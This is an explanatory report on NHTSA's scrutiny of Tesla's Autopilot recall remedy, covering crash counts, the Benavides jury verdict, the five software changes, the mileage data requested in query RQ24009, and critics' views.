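The same argument has since come up over FSD. In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained to NHTSA that Tesla had compared its own air-bag crashes with federal data on tow-away crashes, a broader group that includes many milder ones. According to their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds.

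The crash counts that critics cite against Tesla can also mislead, because they are unadjusted and so favour companies with small fleets and poor telematics. IoT World Today's *Teslas Using Autopilot Involved in 273 Crashes Since July* (2022) reported that Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems in the first months of reporting under the Standing General Order. NHTSA held that telematics did not fully explain the gap between Tesla and its rivals, but said it had not relied on a simple comparison of counts. It based the defect finding on what happened in the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver could have avoided it. Autopilot could therefore have a lower crash rate than manual driving and still have the defect NHTSA described.

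### How a jury divided the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

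McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's set speed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) wrote that some Autopilot features stayed on, but the two sides disagreed about which. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road, monitored the driver with a camera, and designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it.

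The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. McGee was not a defendant in the case.

So the jurors accepted Tesla's main argument, that the driver was mostly to blame, but still held the company liable. NHTSA had reasoned similarly about foreseeable misuse. However, the verdict only modestly supports the agency's finding, because it concerns a single crash under Florida law, and the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which made the case against Tesla harder to make than in most of the crashes ODI reviewed.

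Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the judgment would deter companies from developing new safety features. The chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

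## The Autopilot software fix and whether it worked

Tesla first sent the Autopilot remedy to cars with a cabin camera and either of its two newest driver-assistance computers, Hardware 3 or Hardware 4. These cars got it in software version 2023.44.30, starting around 12 December 2023. The rest, including every recalled car without a cabin camera, were to get it at "a later date", according to Tesla's web page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*.

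Tesla used the word "prevent" in the title of that page, but in the text it promised only extra controls to "further encourage" drivers to keep supervising the car. Tesla did not remove Autosteer.

### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, pairs each part of the remedy with a problem.

Tesla added a setting called single-pull activation to reduce mode confusion. Drivers had previously started Autopilot with a double pull of a stalk, and overriding Autosteer left cruise control on. With the new setting on, one pull starts both Autosteer and cruise control, and an accidental override cancels both. The car then slows more sharply, so the driver is more likely to notice that Autosteer has stopped.

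However, cars that got the remedy over the air kept the double pull until the owner selected the new setting in a menu. The owner could also change it back, and staff at NHTSA's vehicle research centre found they could do this while driving. Making this part optional seems ill-suited to the problem, because a driver who has never noticed Autosteer switching off has no reason to look for a setting that makes it more obvious. Tesla may have made it optional for drivers who like to steer around a pothole without losing cruise control, but it has not published its reasons.

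NHTSA was also concerned that drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway. Tesla still allowed this but, by NHTSA's description, made the attention checks stricter when a car on such a road approaches a traffic control, such as a traffic light or a stop sign. Tesla's page for owners described the change more broadly, as extra checks both outside controlled-access highways and when approaching traffic controls. The difference would matter on a rural road where trucks turn in from farm entrances and there are no traffic controls for miles, because a driver there would get no extra checks under NHTSA's description.

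Some drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on, so Tesla increased the monitoring just after engagement. It later changed the sensitivity of this check and its sample window, the period over which the software gathers evidence about the driver. NHTSA did not say whether the new version was stricter or more lenient. Because a manufacturer can revise an over-the-air remedy at any time, a test of the December software may not apply to what was in the cars by spring.

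Tesla introduced a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail the checks. NHTSA's explanation of the rules is a little hard to follow. A driver gets a strike for letting an alert escalate or for receiving frequent warnings, although other conditions may apply. After three strikes, the car forces Autopilot off, which counts as one "strikeout". Drivers are suspended after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera. If that reading is right, a driver needs at least nine strikes to lose Autopilot for a week. The suspension comes too late for someone who crashes during an early lapse, and it can only affect drivers whose inattention the car detects. Most of the drivers in the emergency-vehicle crashes that started the investigation had satisfied the car's checks.

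Tesla also enlarged the text of the attention warning and moved it higher on the centre screen, closer to the driver's line of sight, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y. Those models have no separate display behind the steering wheel, so the driver has to glance sideways to read a warning. The change makes a warning easier to see, but it would not have helped in the four emergency-vehicle crashes where the car gave no attention alert during the final period of Autopilot use.

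Cars without a cabin camera had a separate threshold for suspending Autopilot and still relied on steering-wheel torque to check that the driver was paying attention, so the fix probably added least in the cars whose checks were already weakest. NHTSA asked Tesla whether the recall had changed the camera's role, and how the camera affects the type and timing of alerts.

None of the five parts of the fix deals directly with loss of traction, which accounted for almost a third of the 467 crashes that led to the recall. A more attentive driver might switch Autosteer off in heavy rain, but none of the listed changes stops anyone from switching it on.

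### Why NHTSA opened a recall query

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars, and opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy worked. The agency already had several reasons to doubt that it did, including the optional single-pull setting.

NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy installed. In a preliminary analysis, it classed nine as frontal impacts, six as losses of traction and five as accidental overrides of Autosteer. NHTSA had learned of the crashes mainly through the Standing General Order, and its opening document lists no injuries or deaths among them.

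The proportions are almost the same as before the recall. Frontal crashes made up 45 per cent of both sets, while traction crashes went from 31 to 30 per cent and override crashes from 24 to 25. This suggests that the remedy did not work much better on one kind of crash than on the others, though a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a moderate shift. The remedy could still have cut all three kinds equally, which would leave the proportions unchanged.

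Staff at NHTSA's research centre also compared the warnings before and after the update, with the cabin camera obscured in the updated condition, and could not find a difference in when the sequence of warnings began. Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, reported more broadly than NHTSA had written that the agency could not find any difference between the old and new warnings. The test concerned when the warnings started, so it doesn't contradict Tesla's statement that it made them larger, and it doesn't show how an updated car behaves when the camera can see the driver. But it does suggest that the checks that rely on the steering wheel did not trigger warnings any sooner after the update, which would matter most in cars without a cabin camera.

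Tesla later released two updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, in which the tyres ride up on a film of water and lose their grip. The other was meant to reduce high-speed collisions in captive turn lanes, where traffic has to turn. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It asked Tesla how many crashes the company had expected each update to prevent, how many each had prevented, and whether the company would file a recall.

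NHTSA included the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, among the vehicles in the query. Tesla had told owners that the recall did not affect it.

### What 20 crashes can show

The 20 crashes show that all three crash types continued after the remedy, but judging whether they became rarer would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on.

All figures in the following table are invented except the 20 crashes. Suppose there were 2 crashes of these types per 100 million miles on Autopilot before the recall.

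| Invented miles on Autopilot with the remedy | Crashes | Crashes per 100 million miles | Change from the invented earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20 | 1 | Halved |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2 | None |
| 500 million | 20 | 4 | Doubled |

The same count could mean that the remedy was a success, made no difference or did harm.

Chance also affects the crash counts. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 over the same distance, using the usual 95 per cent range. In the invented case of a billion miles, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 per cent lower than before the recall to more than 50 per cent higher. For the five override crashes alone, the range is about 2 to 12, so they are very weak evidence of whether the single-pull setting helped.

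The count is no better as a defense of Tesla than as a criticism. NHTSA found 216 crashes of the three types in the last year or so of crashes it reviewed before the recall, or about 18 a month, compared with 20 in the four and a half months after the remedy began to go out, or fewer than five a month. But many cars did not have the remedy for that whole period, and the later count came from a first look at the reports NHTSA had so far, whereas the earlier one came from a long review.

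In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query because Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. If similar delays affected reports from early 2024, the 20 crashes would be an undercount.

### The figures NHTSA asked for

The Standing General Order does not require manufacturers to report mileage, as the senators noted in their letter from Senator Markey's office. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for it directly in a May 2024 letter. The agency requested monthly totals from January 2021 up to the recall, with and without Autopilot in use. For the period after the recall, it requested weekly totals for driving on Autopilot with the remedy, on Autopilot without the remedy, and with Autopilot off.

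With those numbers, investigators could compare crash rates before and after the update. Weather would complicate the comparison, since the first months after the update fell in winter and spring, when wet or icy roads could cause more crashes from lost traction. Data from miles driven with Autopilot off would help investigators account for this, because bad weather should affect those miles too.

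Investigators could also compare cars with and without the remedy in the same week. But the cars that got it first were newer and had cameras, so they might have crashed less even without it. NHTSA asked for mileage by model, model year and hardware version, which would let it compare similar cars. It also asked when each car had access to FSD, including free trials, because some owners would have been using FSD instead of Autopilot.

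The hydroplaning update is harder to deal with. If traction crashes fell after Tesla released it, the recall might deserve none of the credit.

NHTSA also requested measures such as the weekly number of hands-on-wheel warnings. These are ambiguous by themselves, because a rise in warnings could mean that the system had become stricter or that drivers had become less attentive. Details of individual crashes may be more useful. For each crash, NHTSA asked for the car's speed at impact and the time between the last warning and the collision.

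The agency also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent and whether it had tested the designs on human participants. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations.

### How many cars have the remedy

Installation is much better documented. In the first quarter of 2024, Tesla reported that 1,821,966 cars, or 89.7 per cent of those recalled, had received the remedy. The share reached 97.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By the end of 2025, it was 98.8 per cent, or 2,007,492 cars, which left 23,728 without the remedy.

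The share among cars still in use is probably a little higher, because at least some of the missing 23,728 are likely no longer on American roads. Tesla reported that none of the recalled cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported, but that is hard to believe of two million cars, some of them more than ten years old.

A completion rate of 98.8 per cent is excellent for a recall this large, but it measures only how many cars have the update, not whether their owners have turned on single-pull activation or pay more attention to the road.

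### The critics and Tesla's defence

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, thought Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". He told Krisher that other companies would start issuing inadequate remedies too if NHTSA did not respond forcefully. He also doubted Tesla had done much analysis to show that the changes would improve safety, and objected to a remedy that owners had to switch on themselves.

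Koopman's objection to the single-pull setting is well founded because it follows from how Tesla delivered the feature. His doubt about Tesla's analysis was a guess when he raised it in May 2024. Answers to NHTSA's questions about testing and predicted effectiveness would help show whether it was justified.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies automated vehicles, said that a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away", and that no monitoring technology can force that driver to pay attention. Her research suggests that once a car takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and many drivers come to rely on the system too much.

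If Cummings is right, there is a limit to what even well-designed warnings can achieve. Limiting where Autopilot works would then be more promising, because distracted drivers would face fewer situations that require a quick reaction. Safety experts told Krisher that NHTSA could require such a limit, seek further changes to the remedy, or force Tesla to disable Autopilot until it was fixed.

Cummings also suspected that Tesla had laid off employees with expertise in human behaviour during its job cuts that spring. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every human-factors job involved in designing Autopilot and say whether each still existed.

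Tesla bases its defence on the driver's responsibility. On its recall page, the company told owners that the cars were safe to drive, though the risk of a collision might rise if a driver misused Autosteer. It presented the remedy as an addition to controls the cars already had.

On this view, a crash in an updated car may show only that its driver failed to supervise it, and that could be true of all 20 crashes. But Tesla's own filing described the defect as controls that might not be sufficient to prevent misuse, so blaming the drivers does not show that the controls are now sufficient.

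### Tesla's answers and the status of the query

Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to treat all of them as confidential, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA may have had the mileage figures since that summer, but outsiders cannot use them to calculate a crash rate.

Answers about the design of the five changes and Tesla's human-factors work took longer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gives 28 August as the deadline for these, after the agency introduced a new system for uploading documents. Tesla then had technical trouble with that system, and NHTSA gave the company until 4 September to send its attachments about the updates Tesla had left out of the recall.

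*NHTSA Investigations*, an unofficial listing by RecallCheck, showed RQ24009 as still open in April 2026, almost two years after it began. The listing seems to have been fairly up to date, because it showed the preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility as closed, and NHTSA had moved that case to an engineering analysis only in March.

### Autopilot's withdrawal from new cars

Tesla dropped Autopilot from new cars in the United States and Canada on 22 January 2026, while the query was still open, CBT News reported in *Tesla restructures Autopilot features*. Tesla had included the system on every car for nearly seven years, according to Electrek.

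Money was probably one reason for the move, which CBT News linked to Tesla's efforts to increase its recurring revenue as growth slowed. Pressure from California may also have contributed. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) describes the move as a likely response to the state's threat to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days because the state considered the name "Autopilot" misleading.

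The withdrawal was not worldwide. Tesla's undated page for the United Arab Emirates, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, describes Autopilot as standard on every new car.

A new car with only cruise control has no Autosteer to cancel, so it cannot cause the confusion that the single-pull setting was meant to reduce. Buyers can get automated steering by subscribing to FSD (Supervised), but NHTSA excluded that system from the Autopilot data it requested for RQ24009.
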